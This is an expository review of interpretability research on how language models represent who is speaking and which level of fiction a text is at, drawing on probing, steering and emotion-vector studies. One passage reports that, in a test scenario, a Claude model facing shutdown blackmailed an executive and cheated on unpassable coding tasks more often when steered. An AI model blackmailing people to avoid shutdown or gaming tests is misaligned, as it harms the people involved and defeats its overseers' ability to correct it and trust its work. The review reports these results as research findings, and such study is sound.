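# Causal and correlational evidence that language models represent speakers and levels of fiction

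## Speakers, fictional levels and what it means for a model to use them

A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. The text may be a dialogue between a user and an assistant, or a novel in which a character tells a story of her own. The right continuation depends on whose words come next and which world they belong to. A character who has never left Lima should not describe Oslo from memory, and an assistant asked about today's weather should not describe the weather in the novel it has just written. Current models handle these distinctions well enough to sustain long stories and conversations. Researchers study what happens inside the models as they do this by reading and altering their internal states. Most of this work concerns speakers and personas, the characters that users and developers have a model speak as. Far less of it concerns stories inside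 stories.

### Speaker and level

The everyday word "speaker" covers several roles. Goffman (1981), in *Forms of Talk*, separated the animator, who physically produces the words, from the author, who chose them, and the principal, who is committed to what they say. When a press secretary reads out a statement, the secretary is the animator, a speechwriter may be the author, and the head of state is the principal. Talk can also contain figures, who are characters in the world the talk is about and can speak in that world. Goodwin and Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, analyze a street quarrel in which a boy named Chopper tells a story that makes his opponent Tony look like a coward, and quotes Tony in it. The voice is Chopper's, but the "I" in the quoted line refers to Tony. Chopper also laughs as he says the line, which adds his own comment on Tony, so a single line of talk has two sources.

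A language model is, in Goffman's terms, the animator of everything it writes, so identifying the animator doesn't help distinguish one stretch of its output from another. Here, *speaker* therefore means the person or character whose words we are reading, whoever produces the tokens. Goodwin and Goodwin object that Goffman's scheme is a static typology and that it reduces listeners to points on a grid. This is a real gap in an account of face-to-face conversation, but it matters less for written text, where the model receives no gaze or gesture.

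Embedding can go deeper than one quotation. Goffman gives a nonfictional example, "I think that I said I once lived that sort of life", in which the current speaker reports an earlier self who reported a still earlier one. The handbook entry *Narrative Levels* (2014) sets out the standard vocabulary for fictions, which comes from the literary theorist Gérard Genette. The act of telling a story is extradiegetic, meaning outside the story's world, and the events told are intradiegetic. If a character inside the story tells another story, the events of that second story are metadiegetic. Whatever a narrator recounts is one level further in than the act of recounting it. Here, *level* means the number of fictions that enclose a stretch of text: 0 for the conversation itself, 1 for a story told in it, and 2 for a story told inside that story.

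Speaker and level often change together, but either can change alone. Marie-Laure Ryan, whose scheme the same entry describes, distinguishes the boundary a text crosses when someone new begins to speak from the one it crosses when the world changes. A conversation between two people in one room crosses only the speech boundary, while *Alice in Wonderland* crosses only the world boundary because the same narrator reports both worlds. A tale told by a character crosses both. Ryan compares the movement between levels to a stack of cafeteria trays, which a new story pushes down and which pops back up when that story ends. A *frame* is the setting in which a stretch of text counts as said, meaning who is speaking and at which level of fiction.

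### Two example texts

The first example varies the speaker and keeps the fictional level fixed. Ana lives in Lima and Ben lives in Oslo. One of them says, "I am going home now." The sentence doesn't mention a city or a person's name, so to tell which city the speaker is going to, a reader has to work out who is speaking and then recall where that person lives.

English has a firm rule for the first step. Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025) explain in *Un-considering Contextual Information* that "I" refers to whoever makes the utterance, whatever the surrounding story makes plausible, and that direct quotation shifts the reference to the person quoted. If Ben says *Ana said that I am going home*, the traveller is Ben and the city is Oslo. If "that" is replaced with a comma and quotation marks, giving *Ana said, "I am going home"*, the traveller is Ana and the city is Lima.

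A *surface cue* is a word, name, tag, punctuation mark or style that tends to accompany a frame and that a model could use instead of the frame itself. In many texts the name nearest to "I" is the speaker's, so a model could often identify the speaker by picking the nearest name. This method fails on the sentence *"Ana, I am going home now," said Ben*, because the nearest name belongs to the listener.

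The second example varies the fictional level. The sky is blue in the world of the conversation, green in a novel, and red in a play that people in the novel put on. A reader who puts the novel down and looks up sees a blue sky. A spectator who steps outside the novel's theatre at the interval sees a green one, and a character in the play sees a red one. If the text introduces the colours in that order, a model that repeats the most recent colour will say red in all three cases, which is right only for the character in the play.

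*Truth in fiction* (Lewis, 1978) treats such statements as carrying a prefix, "in such-and-such fiction", which the writer may leave unspoken. The sky is red *in the play in the novel*, and dropping one or both prefixes changes whether the sentence is true. On Lewis's analysis, a claim is true in a fiction if it holds in the worlds where the fiction is told as known fact and which otherwise differ least from a reference world. That reference can be our world, or the world as the fiction's community of origin believes it to be. The choice matters when one fiction is nested in another. If the play had never mentioned the sky, the first reference would make its sky blue, and the second would make it green, because the people who wrote the play live under a green sky. The example gives a colour at every level so that there is one right answer.

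### What a model computes on the way to an answer

A model receives text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position. The vector at one token after one layer is an *activation*. Writing it as h, with i for the position of the token and ℓ for the layer, the update is roughly

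h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + attention(i, ℓ) + MLP(i, ℓ)

Of the two added terms, *attention* uses the activations at the current position and all earlier ones, while the MLP, a small network inside each layer, uses only the activation at the current position, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into probabilities for the next token. Because each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the running total, which researchers call the residual stream, to a shared memory that later layers can read. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which a model's parts pass information across layers and positions.

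Two consequences matter for frames. First, attention only looks backwards. In *"I am going home now," said Ben*, the activation at "I" cannot contain the fact that Ben is speaking unless earlier text indicated it, because "said Ben" comes later. An experimenter who looks for the speaker at that token may find nothing, even in a model that tracks speakers perfectly. Second, when the model reaches the end of the question and has to produce a city, it could use attention to reach the same answer in two ways. It might retrieve a representation of Ben as the speaker that was stored at an earlier token, or it might go back to the words "said Ben" and "Ben lives in Oslo" and infer the answer only then.

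### Three hypotheses

That leaves three accounts of a model that answers "Oslo". On the *cue-reading* hypothesis, the model works out each answer anew from surface cues, and no internal state stands for the speaker or the level. On the *idle-information* hypothesis, its activations encode the frame, but its answers don't depend on it. On the *use* hypothesis, its activations encode the frame and its answers depend on it.

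Whether a model reads cues or uses speaker information, everything it knows about the current speaker comes from the text or from what training has taught it about texts of that sort. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applies the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that computing on a sentence cannot add information about it. Under a mild further assumption, a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence did. *Before the Choice* (2026) accordingly focuses on how the information already in the input comes to be organised and used. For frames, the organisation to look for is a junction. If a model uses speaker information, quite different cues (a tag after the quotation, a name and colon as in a play script, a recognisable way of talking) should lead to the same internal state, and quite different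 answers should draw on that state, such as where the speaker is going or whose sister has just been mentioned. A cue-reading model would need a separate route from each sort of cue to each sort of answer.

There are well-documented cases of models computing information without using it, as the idle-information hypothesis proposes, though it is not obvious why they would. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a language model had output the wrong one of several candidate values. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations, recovered the right value from the model's last layer on 74% of those trials, where chance was about 2%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision model that counts objects and found mismatches in both directions between what probes could read and what affected the answer. At the last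 layer, probes could read the count from the positions covering the objects, yet replacing the activations there no longer changed the model's answer. At middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer, though probes could read little of the count there. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites similar work on human vision, in which the category of a seen object could be decoded from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

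None of the three hypotheses has to hold for a whole model. The vision result already shows that information can be used in one layer and not in another. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) tentatively concludes that one model's representation of narrative is a mixture of narrative structure and regularities in the wording. A model might also track speakers properly but rely on cues for levels of fiction, or track both properly in short texts and neither in long ones. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model's internal representations of what is factual shifted much more after the model had played a role in a conversation than after an openly fictional story, which gives some reason to treat speakers and levels of fiction separately.

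### Why correct answers do not settle it

All three hypotheses predict "Oslo", so that answer cannot distinguish between them. Correct answers often fail to rule out even crude shortcuts, as a study by Oğuz and colleagues shows. They wrote 1,600 multiple-choice questions about "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow", with and without quotation marks, and set each sentence in a context that favoured either the right reading or the wrong one. They tested four models of the 2024 generation, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On "I" without quotation marks, the models averaged 99%. They also scored very high on "tomorrow" without quotation marks, but only because they picked the same reading almost every time, quoted or not, and that reading is correct when there is no quotation. They therefore scored extremely low on the quoted sentences. For "here" outside quotation marks, their answers followed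 the context almost entirely, with accuracy above 96% when it favoured the right reading and below 2% when it favoured the wrong one.

These models are old now, and newer ones may well pass the whole test, but the difficulty would remain. A careful set of questions can rule out the shortcuts that its designers thought of, such as the nearest name, the latest colour or a fixed preference, but not the others. It also cannot distinguish cue-reading from idle information, because a model with idle frame information gives, by definition, the same answers it would have given without it. Wrong answers are ambiguous too. A model that sends Ben to Lima may have lost track of who was speaking, or it may have identified the speaker correctly but not used that information, as on the 74% of trials above. Oğuz and colleagues note the same limit on their own results, because they tested the models as black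 boxes and the reasons for the behaviour lie inside.

### Harding's three conditions

Testing whether a model represents a speaker requires a criterion for representation. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding gives the most explicit one for language models in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). Under this criterion, part of a model represents a property of its input, relative to some task, when its activations carry information about the property, the model uses that information to perform the task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Harding proposes an experiment to test each condition.

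**Information.** Take a few thousand variants of the Ana and Ben text, with Ana speaking in half of them and Ben in the other half. Record the activation at a chosen token and layer in each, train a probe on some of the variants to name the speaker, and test it on the rest. Success on the unseen texts shows that the activations carry information about the speaker, and the probe's error puts a figure on it. The mutual information between speaker Z and activation h is

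I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the speaker before anyone looks at the activation, and H(Z | h) is what remains afterwards. With two equally likely speakers H(Z) is 1 bit. The probe's average loss can never be smaller than the remaining uncertainty, so a loss of 0.2 bits guarantees that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about who is speaking. Probes therefore bear on this condition and, by themselves, on neither of the others. An idle state passes the test as easily as a working one. So does a bare record of the nearest name, if the nearest name is always the speaker's.

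To show that a model **uses** speaker information, the experimenter has to intervene. Harding asks for a change to the activation that makes the speaker harder to read for every probe that plausibly resembles how the rest of the model might read it, while leaving other properties as they were. If the model's answers then get worse, it was using the information. In the example, the change should blur whether Ana or Ben is speaking but preserve the information that Ana lives in Lima, that Ben lives in Oslo and that the question asks for a city. A model that depends on the blurred information should begin to waver between Lima and Oslo. If it answers "Paris", or stops making sense, the intervention has damaged something else. If it still answers "Oslo", it may not have been using that information, but it may also have a second copy elsewhere, or attention may have retrieved the speaker tag again.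 Removal experiments test for use most directly. Steering (adding a chosen vector to the activations) and patching (copying activations in from another run) also provide evidence, by changing the information rather than deleting it.

Such experiments are weakest at meeting the requirement that an intervention change only the property being tested. Harding concedes that nobody can check every other property, so researchers have to pick the ones that figure in some rival explanation. For speakers, the obvious rivals are the surface cues. Harding adds that when two properties are correlated closely enough in the data, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. A set of texts in which the speaker's name is always the one nearest to "I" creates this situation, and no intervention on those texts alone will resolve it.

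**Misrepresentation.** Suppose the model reads *"Ana, I am going home now," said Ben* and answers "Lima". It may have represented Ana as the speaker. Harding's test is to change the activation so that probes read the true speaker from it, again leaving the rest alone, and see whether the answer improves. If the answer changes to "Oslo", the mistake was in the speaker information. If it stays "Lima", the mistake more likely occurred later, perhaps when the model looked up the city. Steering and patching can both change the activation in this way, but Harding warns that patching in an activation from another text corrects the mistake only if the model represented the speaker correctly in that text. The experimenter needs independent grounds for thinking it did.

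A state must be able to be wrong to count as a representation, so carrying information is not enough. Smoke carries information about fire, and on the philosopher Fred Dretske's view, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, carrying information is factive, meaning that a state can carry the information that Ben is speaking only if he is. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) traces the worry about error to what Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a state appears whenever Ben speaks and also whenever someone addresses Ben by name. It might represent *Ben is speaking* and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent *Ben is speaking or Ben's name is close by* and always be right. The same problem arises in deciding whether a model's state represents a speaker or a surface cue.

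Not everyone accepts this third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains a system's successes or failures by itself, so the possibility of error does not help diagnose whether something is a representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for deciding when a model has beliefs. They may be right about the definition, but the condition is still useful for guiding experiments on frames, because a model's errors often occur where the nearest name is not the speaker's. *Representation in large language models* also prefers a general account to one that, like Harding's, ties representation to a task. For frames the tie is useful, because a model that uses information about the speaker to interpret "I" may not do so for "here". Oğuz and colleagues report very different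 scores for the two words.

A state could satisfy the condition on use and still not be a record of the speaker. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, which an intervention establishes by changing the output, from its causal role, which is the function it performs. Blurring a state that merely helps the model find names in the text would also spoil the model's answers about Ana and Ben. To tell the two apart, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the supposed function in advance and deriving from it which outputs should change and which should not. If the state records who is speaking, switching it from Ana to Ben should change the destination the model gives for the speaker from Lima to Oslo, but should not change its answer to a plain question about where Ana lives.

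## What probes have found about who is speaking and at what level

Harding's first condition is that a model's activations carry information about a property, and researchers usually test it with probes. Two studies from 2026 are closely relevant to frames, though neither trained a probe to identify the speaker or the level. One looked for an emotion and the other for the truth of an answer, both of which depend on the frame, and each tracked that property as the speaker or the setting changed.

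### How a linear probe works

The simplest probes are linear. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes them as

logits = Wh + b

Here h is the activation, W holds one row of weights for each possible answer, b holds one constant for each answer, and the logits are the resulting scores. With only two answers, Ana and Ben, a single row w is enough:

P(Ana | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

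The product w · h multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ turns the total into a probability. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it an activation lies.

Training the probe adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels of the training texts as closely as possible. If Ana speaks in half of the unseen texts and Ben in the other half, accuracy near 50% means the probe does no better than guessing. Accuracy of 95% means that activations differ between the two speakers in a way that a weighted sum can detect.

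A cruder method needs no fitting. For an emotion e, the researcher subtracts one average from another:

v(e) = (mean activation over texts with emotion e) − (mean activation over texts with all emotions)

She measures an emotion in a new text by how far the text's activation extends along v(e). She compares two such directions by their cosine similarity, u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, or *orthogonal*. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal, so a high cosine is unlikely to arise by chance.

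Neither method intervenes on the model, so a probe's accuracy is correlational evidence. The researcher picked w because it predicts her labels, and the model may never compute that sum. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), a study of speech recognition, points out that a probe can succeed by using a correlate that the model doesn't use. Testing whether a probe relies only on the words can narrow down what it detects, but can't show that the model uses that information.

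Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, compared probe accuracy with causal effect in two small Qwen2.5 models. Probes given only how far a tweet's activations extended along eight emotion directions told positive tweets from negative ones with 88.66% and 90.70% accuracy. The researchers then deleted those directions while the models themselves classified tweets. Accuracy fell by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than when they deleted random directions, with the size of the disturbance matched. The models may also have held the same information along other directions, but the high probe scores were a poor guide to how much these eight mattered to the models' classifications.

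### Whose emotion, on whose turn

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. The team then computed a difference-of-means vector for each emotion. They call these vectors probes, although they did not train them as classifiers. They took most of their readings from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

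They first looked at ordinary exchanges in which the user's mood and a sensible reply would differ, such as a message from someone who has had chest pains for weeks and is sure they aren't serious. Readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with those at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply (r = 0.11). Readings at the colon also predicted the emotional content of the reply better than those at the end of the user's message (r = 0.87 against 0.59). The readings therefore change with the turn, but these results don't show what happens to the user's emotion while the Assistant is speaking. The model might drop it or keep it in a form these vectors don't detect.

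Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and assigned each speaker a random emotion. For every emotion, they computed four directions, one for each combination of whose emotion it is and whose turn it is. For example, they found the direction for "the Human's fear on the Assistant's turns" by averaging activations over the Assistant's words in all the dialogues where the Human is afraid.

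The grid can distinguish three ways a model might store emotions. It might represent one general mood, whoever feels it. It might use one set of directions for the Human and another for the Assistant, regardless of who is speaking. Or it might use one set for the current speaker and another for the other party.

| Pair of directions for the same emotion | One general mood | Fixed sets per character | Relative to current speaker | Found |
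|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human's on Human's turns; Assistant's on Assistant's turns | similar | different | similar | highly similar |
| Assistant's on Human's turns; Human's on Assistant's turns | similar | different | similar | highly similar |
| Human's on Human's turns; Human's on Assistant's turns | similar | similar | different | nearly orthogonal |
| Human's on Assistant's turns; Assistant's on Assistant's turns | similar | different | different | nearly orthogonal |

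Only the relative scheme fits all four rows. Claude's activations have one direction for the present speaker's fear and another for the other speaker's fear, and the Human and the Assistant switch between these roles at every turn. The two sets of emotion directions have a similar layout, in that emotions close together in one set are close together in the other, although the sets themselves point in different directions. In the example of Ana and Ben, a model using this scheme would store "the speaker lives in Oslo" while Ben talks and "the other one lives in Oslo" when Ana replies. Such a code would suit the word "I", whose reference also changes with the speaker.

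The similarities in the table are stronger evidence than the differences. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built directions for whether a model is being tested, varying the wording around the task while keeping the task text identical. Directions built from different wordings had a cosine similarity of about 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for directions built from the same wording and different tasks. Two directions can therefore differ a lot even when they represent the same thing. The match between the directions for the Human's emotion on the Assistant's turns and the Assistant's emotion on the Human's turns is harder to explain unless the model treats the two cases alike. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge a possible flaw in their data. They assigned the emotions at random, but the model that wrote the dialogues may have followed its instructions better when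 the two emotions went together naturally.

"Present speaker" may also be too narrow a name. The vectors from the original stories lie closer to the present-speaker directions than to the other-speaker ones, and many of those stories are in the third person. When a narrator describes a frightened man pacing outside an office, the man is not speaking. In both the stories and the dialogues, somebody's emotion shapes the words that come next, and the paper describes the vectors as tracking the emotion relevant to upcoming text. In dialogue, the person whose emotion shapes the text is nearly always the speaker. Narration could help distinguish that emotion from the speaker's, for instance when a cheerful narrator describes a terrified character.

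### The same directions inside a story

Sofroniew and colleagues next replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names, which they report as Person 1 and Person 2. They recomputed the directions, first from the bare dialogues and then from the same dialogues presented as stories that the Assistant tells at a user's request. Both sets of directions were very similar to the originals.

In the story version, the Assistant writes both characters' lines, so the speaker is no longer the same as whoever produces the tokens. The model's representations of emotion still depend on which character is speaking. If they depended on who was producing the text, both characters would have counted as the Assistant, and the difference between "present" and "other" should have disappeared.

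The story version also moves the dialogue from level 0 to level 1, and the directions hardly change. The code for emotions thus looks relative to the current speaker and indifferent to the level of fiction. It would be a mistake to infer that the model doesn't represent the level at all, because subtracting the means would hide it. Suppose the activation is a sum of a part a(e) that depends on the emotion, a part c(L) that depends on the level, and other things that average out. Every text in the story version is at level 1, so c(1) is in both averages and cancels:

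v(e) = [a(e) + c(1)] − [ā + c(1)] = a(e) − ā

where ā is the average of a(e) over all emotions. The same subtraction at level 0 gives the same answer, however large the difference between c(0) and c(1). A constant marker for "this is the Assistant's turn" would cancel in the same way, and the authors say they cannot rule out representations specific to the Assistant that they did not identify. What the result does count against is a model with separate emotion directions for fictional people.

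If emotions look the same at both levels, a reading alone won't show whose they are. When a user asked for a monologue by a fictional AI that develops goals of its own, the vector for guilt was active throughout. The character might be feeling guilty, or the model might be preparing for the Assistant to sound uneasy about what it is writing. Telling these apart would require a second reading, of the speaker or the level, which the study did not have. The study also used only two speakers at a time and one level of fiction. With three speakers, "the other speaker" could mean either of two people, and a story inside a story has several absent speakers to keep track of.

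Researchers have replicated some of the groundwork for these findings in other models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) recovered the axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotions in two small open models. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found a similar arrangement of emotions in Gemma 2 27B, which was not trained as an assistant. But Hollowell did not repeat the grid of speakers, and he found much of the arrangement already in the model's embeddings, the vectors it assigns to words before taking context into account. The arrangement is therefore weak evidence about whether a model tracks people. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies personas through sparse autoencoder features (directions that are each active on few inputs), labels its examples Model, Self and Other, a related distinction.

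### Emotions that return and emotions that should last

A relative code must be updated whenever attention moves from one person to another. Sofroniew and colleagues observed something like this in 16 short texts of the form "Person A is calm but Person B is angry", each followed by a sentence that mentions both people again. When the text returned to the calm person, perhaps only as "her", the probe reading for calm was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the reading for anger stayed low.

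The pronoun carries no emotion, so the later layers must have brought the calm in from earlier in the text. The model wasn't just copying the most recent emotion word, because that would have given anger at the later mention of the first person. But it could still have found the earlier mention of the same person and copied the emotion word next to it. Neither person is speaking, so the result shows that the model can attach emotions to individuals but not that it works out who is talking.

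The authors also wanted to know whether a speaker's emotion is present all the time, even when it has no bearing on the next word. For this they did train a classifier, a logistic regression that chooses among 15 emotions, so that guessing would score 6.7%. An introduction states how a character feels, and the probe has to recover the feeling from the character's own turns. Its accuracy on unseen texts from the same collection varied with the situation:

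| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind a different one | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Tells a story whose characters show a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's different emotion | 82.6% |

The storytelling row comes closest to a test across levels. When a sad teller describes joyful characters, for example, the probe still detects the teller's sadness during the story. If that result held up, it would mean the model keeps the outer speaker's state available inside the inner story, much as Ryan's stack of trays requires.

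Much of the probe's success may come from the wording of the dialogues. In four of the five situations, a model was given the emotion and wrote the introduction and the character's lines together, so traces of the emotion may have entered the wording. In the neutral situation, only the introduction was added to existing emotionless dialogues, so the lines themselves could not reveal the emotion. Accuracy was lowest there, as one would expect if the probe relied largely on wording in the other situations. At 38.6%, it was still almost six times chance, so some information about the introduction does reach the later turns.

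The probe also did badly on text outside its own collection. When the researchers ran it over a large set of natural documents, its readings were very low overall, and the passages it responded to most had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that it may have fitted quirks of its training texts. They suggested that a lasting emotional state, if there is one, may be represented nonlinearly, or that the model may store it in the attention keys and values at earlier tokens and retrieve it when needed. Such retrieval would fit the finding that emotions came back when a person was mentioned again.

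A related attempt shows that a probe's label can misdescribe what the probe detects. The authors built vectors from dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion and displays another, and labelled them with the hidden emotion. On natural text, the vector for hidden anger responded to people saying "I am not angry" in situations where they might well be. When the authors added these vectors to the model's activations, characters in distress tended to deny their feelings. The vectors seem to represent deflecting an emotion, which is a way of talking, so the authors renamed them accordingly.

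### Steering with the two speakers' emotions

The paper's best-known results come from steering, and they show that the emotion vectors can affect what Claude does. In one test scenario, an AI assistant about to be shut down discovers an executive's affair. An early version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs, and adding a modest amount of the desperation vector raised that to 72%. On programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the rate of cheating was about 5% with the vector subtracted and about 70% with it added. These results do not show that the model uses information about *whose* emotion it is, because the experiments used the vectors from the stories and never changed the owner of the emotion while keeping the emotion the same.

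They did make that comparison in an appendix. The prompt was "Hi, Claude." They steered the Assistant's reply with the vector for either the Assistant's or the Human's emotion on the Assistant's turn. When they added the Assistant's own fear, it began to plead for help, but when they added the Human's fear, it said "You're safe." With the Human's anger added, it apologized as if to someone upset, and with the Human's nervousness added, it offered help.

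A model that uses the distinction should write replies like these, and they are the study's most direct causal evidence that who feels what affects what Claude writes. But they all come from a single prompt, and there is no count of how often each kind of reply occurred. Several also make no sense. For example, adding the Human's surprise made Claude reply as a chauffeur at a luxury car dealership.

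It is also unclear what the other-speaker vectors represent. The vector for the other person's anger has a cosine of 0.355 with the vector for being sorry oneself and 0.338 with the vector for feeling guilty. Steering with the anger vector might produce an apology because the model now represents the user as angry, or because the vector makes the Assistant apologetic without any reference to the user. A researcher could remove the overlap with "sorry" and "guilty", steer again, and ask the model how the user feels. If it still answered "angry", the first explanation would be much more plausible.

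### Factuality that follows the role

If emotions in Claude are stored relative to whoever is speaking, other properties might be too. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, studies how models represent truth, mainly in the open model Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", gave each possible answer as the model's reply, and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a logistic regression on these activations to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones.

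To follow the probe through a conversation, they added up its scores over a set of questions Q:

margin = Σ over q in Q of [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before it becomes a probability, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ is the other one. If "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −3 on the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it subtracts 5. A negative margin therefore means the probe ranks the answers the wrong way round overall, which is a stronger result than failing to tell them apart. The constant b from the probe's formula cancels in each difference, so a drift toward "factual" or "non-factual" that affects both answers equally doesn't change the margin.

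Lampinen and colleagues' first probe failed an easy test. They told the model that it was opposite day and that it should give the reverse of every real answer, and they added two worked examples. The margin became negative, apparently because the probe had learned which answer the model ought to give, which in normal use is the true one. To correct this, they added opposite-day versions of the questions to the probe's training data with their true labels, so that the new probe had to find a direction that separated true answers from false ones whether or not the model was supposed to lie.

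They then replayed two conversations to the model as though it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic, even with the corrected probe. The model's answers moved in the same direction. It answered 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly with no preceding conversation and none correctly after the chakra conversation. A conversation that Gemma had produced itself had a similar effect, so whether the model had written the earlier replies made little difference.

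In the experiment most relevant to speakers, two copies of a language model debate whether they are conscious, and Gemma plays each side in turn. After a few turns, the probe's readings for questions about consciousness swing back and forth with the side Gemma is playing. A permanent shift to one side would not produce this pattern, and neither would a gradual build-up of text on one side, since both sides' arguments stay in context throughout. The probe's direction seems closer to "true according to the part the model is playing" than to "true", which would make it relative in much the same way as Claude's emotion directions.

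The swings may have a simpler cause. Each turn ends with one side's case, so the probe may respond to whatever the text asserted last. Having a debater end a turn by quoting the opponent would separate the two explanations, because the last claim would then differ from the speaker's own view.

### After an openly fictional story

Lampinen and colleagues also had a user ask the model for a science fiction story, then asked their questions outside the story. The probe readings barely moved after a story about a civilization living inside the sun. They moved somewhat more after one about a language model that becomes conscious, though still much less than in the conversations. A model that keeps track of levels of fiction should behave this way, because events in a story don't change what is true outside it.

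But the conversations and the stories differ in more than fictional level. The model itself appears to have made the strange claims in the conversations, whereas it only wrote about them in the stories. A model that didn't represent fictional levels would show the same pattern if its representation of truth depended only on the role it was playing, because it stays in the role of the Assistant while telling a story. The second story, whose protagonist shared the tested model's name, had a larger effect. This might mean that the model partly conflated the character with the Assistant, but it could also be because consciousness is a more debatable subject than life inside the sun, and two stories are too few to tell.

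To test for levels, one could ask a character a question during the story, ask the Assistant the same question after it ends, and check whether the probe's reading changes and then changes back. With a play inside the novel, the reading should change back in two steps. Neither study ran this test or examined nested fiction. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) tests whether models represent events as real, hypothetical or inconceivable, but telling possible events from impossible ones is not enough to identify fiction, because a realistic novel contains only possible events.

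Lampinen and colleagues say they have no straightforward way to verify the causal role of their factuality readings, because they took them after the answer was in place. In an appendix, they intervened on a different direction, which they fitted at the position just before the answer. This direction predicts whether the answer will be "Yes". With no prior conversation, pushing along it made the model say "Yes" more often. After the conversation about chakras, the same push made it say "No" more often, but after the one about consciousness it worked as intended. A researcher who finds a direction for a speaker in plain conversation therefore can't assume that it will have the same effect once the model has taken on a role, or that an effect found in one long conversation will hold in another.

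## Checking that a probe reads more than the words

A change of speaker or fictional level nearly always changes the wording too. Characters have names and habits of speech, stories have stock openings, and chat software puts a tag before each turn. A probe trained on such texts may be responding only to this wording, and you can't rule that out from its accuracy alone. Researchers therefore use several controls, but each excludes only some of the alternative explanations for a high score.

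### Cues that give a frame away

| Cue | What it usually indicates | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Names | The name nearest "I" is the speaker's | The speaker addresses someone by name |
| Quotation marks | A character is speaking, not the narrator | A novel prints its dialogue without them |
| Role tags | The words are the user's or the assistant's | A user pastes in the assistant's last reply |
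| "Once upon a time" | A story is starting, one level further in | A company history opens with the phrase |
| Register | A particular person is talking | Ben imitates Ana |
| Position | The middle of the text is the inner story | The text opens inside the inner story |
| Length | Long passages are narration, short ones dialogue | A character gives a speech |

A probe can easily use all of these cues, because activations carry information about the current word and earlier ones. If a cue matches the label nine times out of ten, the probe will learn to rely on it.

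A classifier can perform well using cues like these, without a language model. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that counts of words and word pairs detected toxic text with an AUC of 0.90. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) For fiction, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* cites Piper and Bagga, who found patterns of words and syntax that predict how narrative a text is. Length alone can also be enough to separate two sets of texts. In one pair of datasets for distinguishing tests from everyday requests, the median test prompt had 248 characters and the median request had 113 before the researcher matched their lengths.

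### Arbitrary labels

A powerful enough probe can learn almost any labelling of its inputs, so a high score might reflect the probe more than the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes read activations from ELMo, a language model of the time, and labelled each word with its part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it occurred. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word goes with which label. They defined

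selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer did about as well on the real task (97.3%) but scored 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have reached most of its real-task score by memorising words. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the identity of each word is easier to read from the first.

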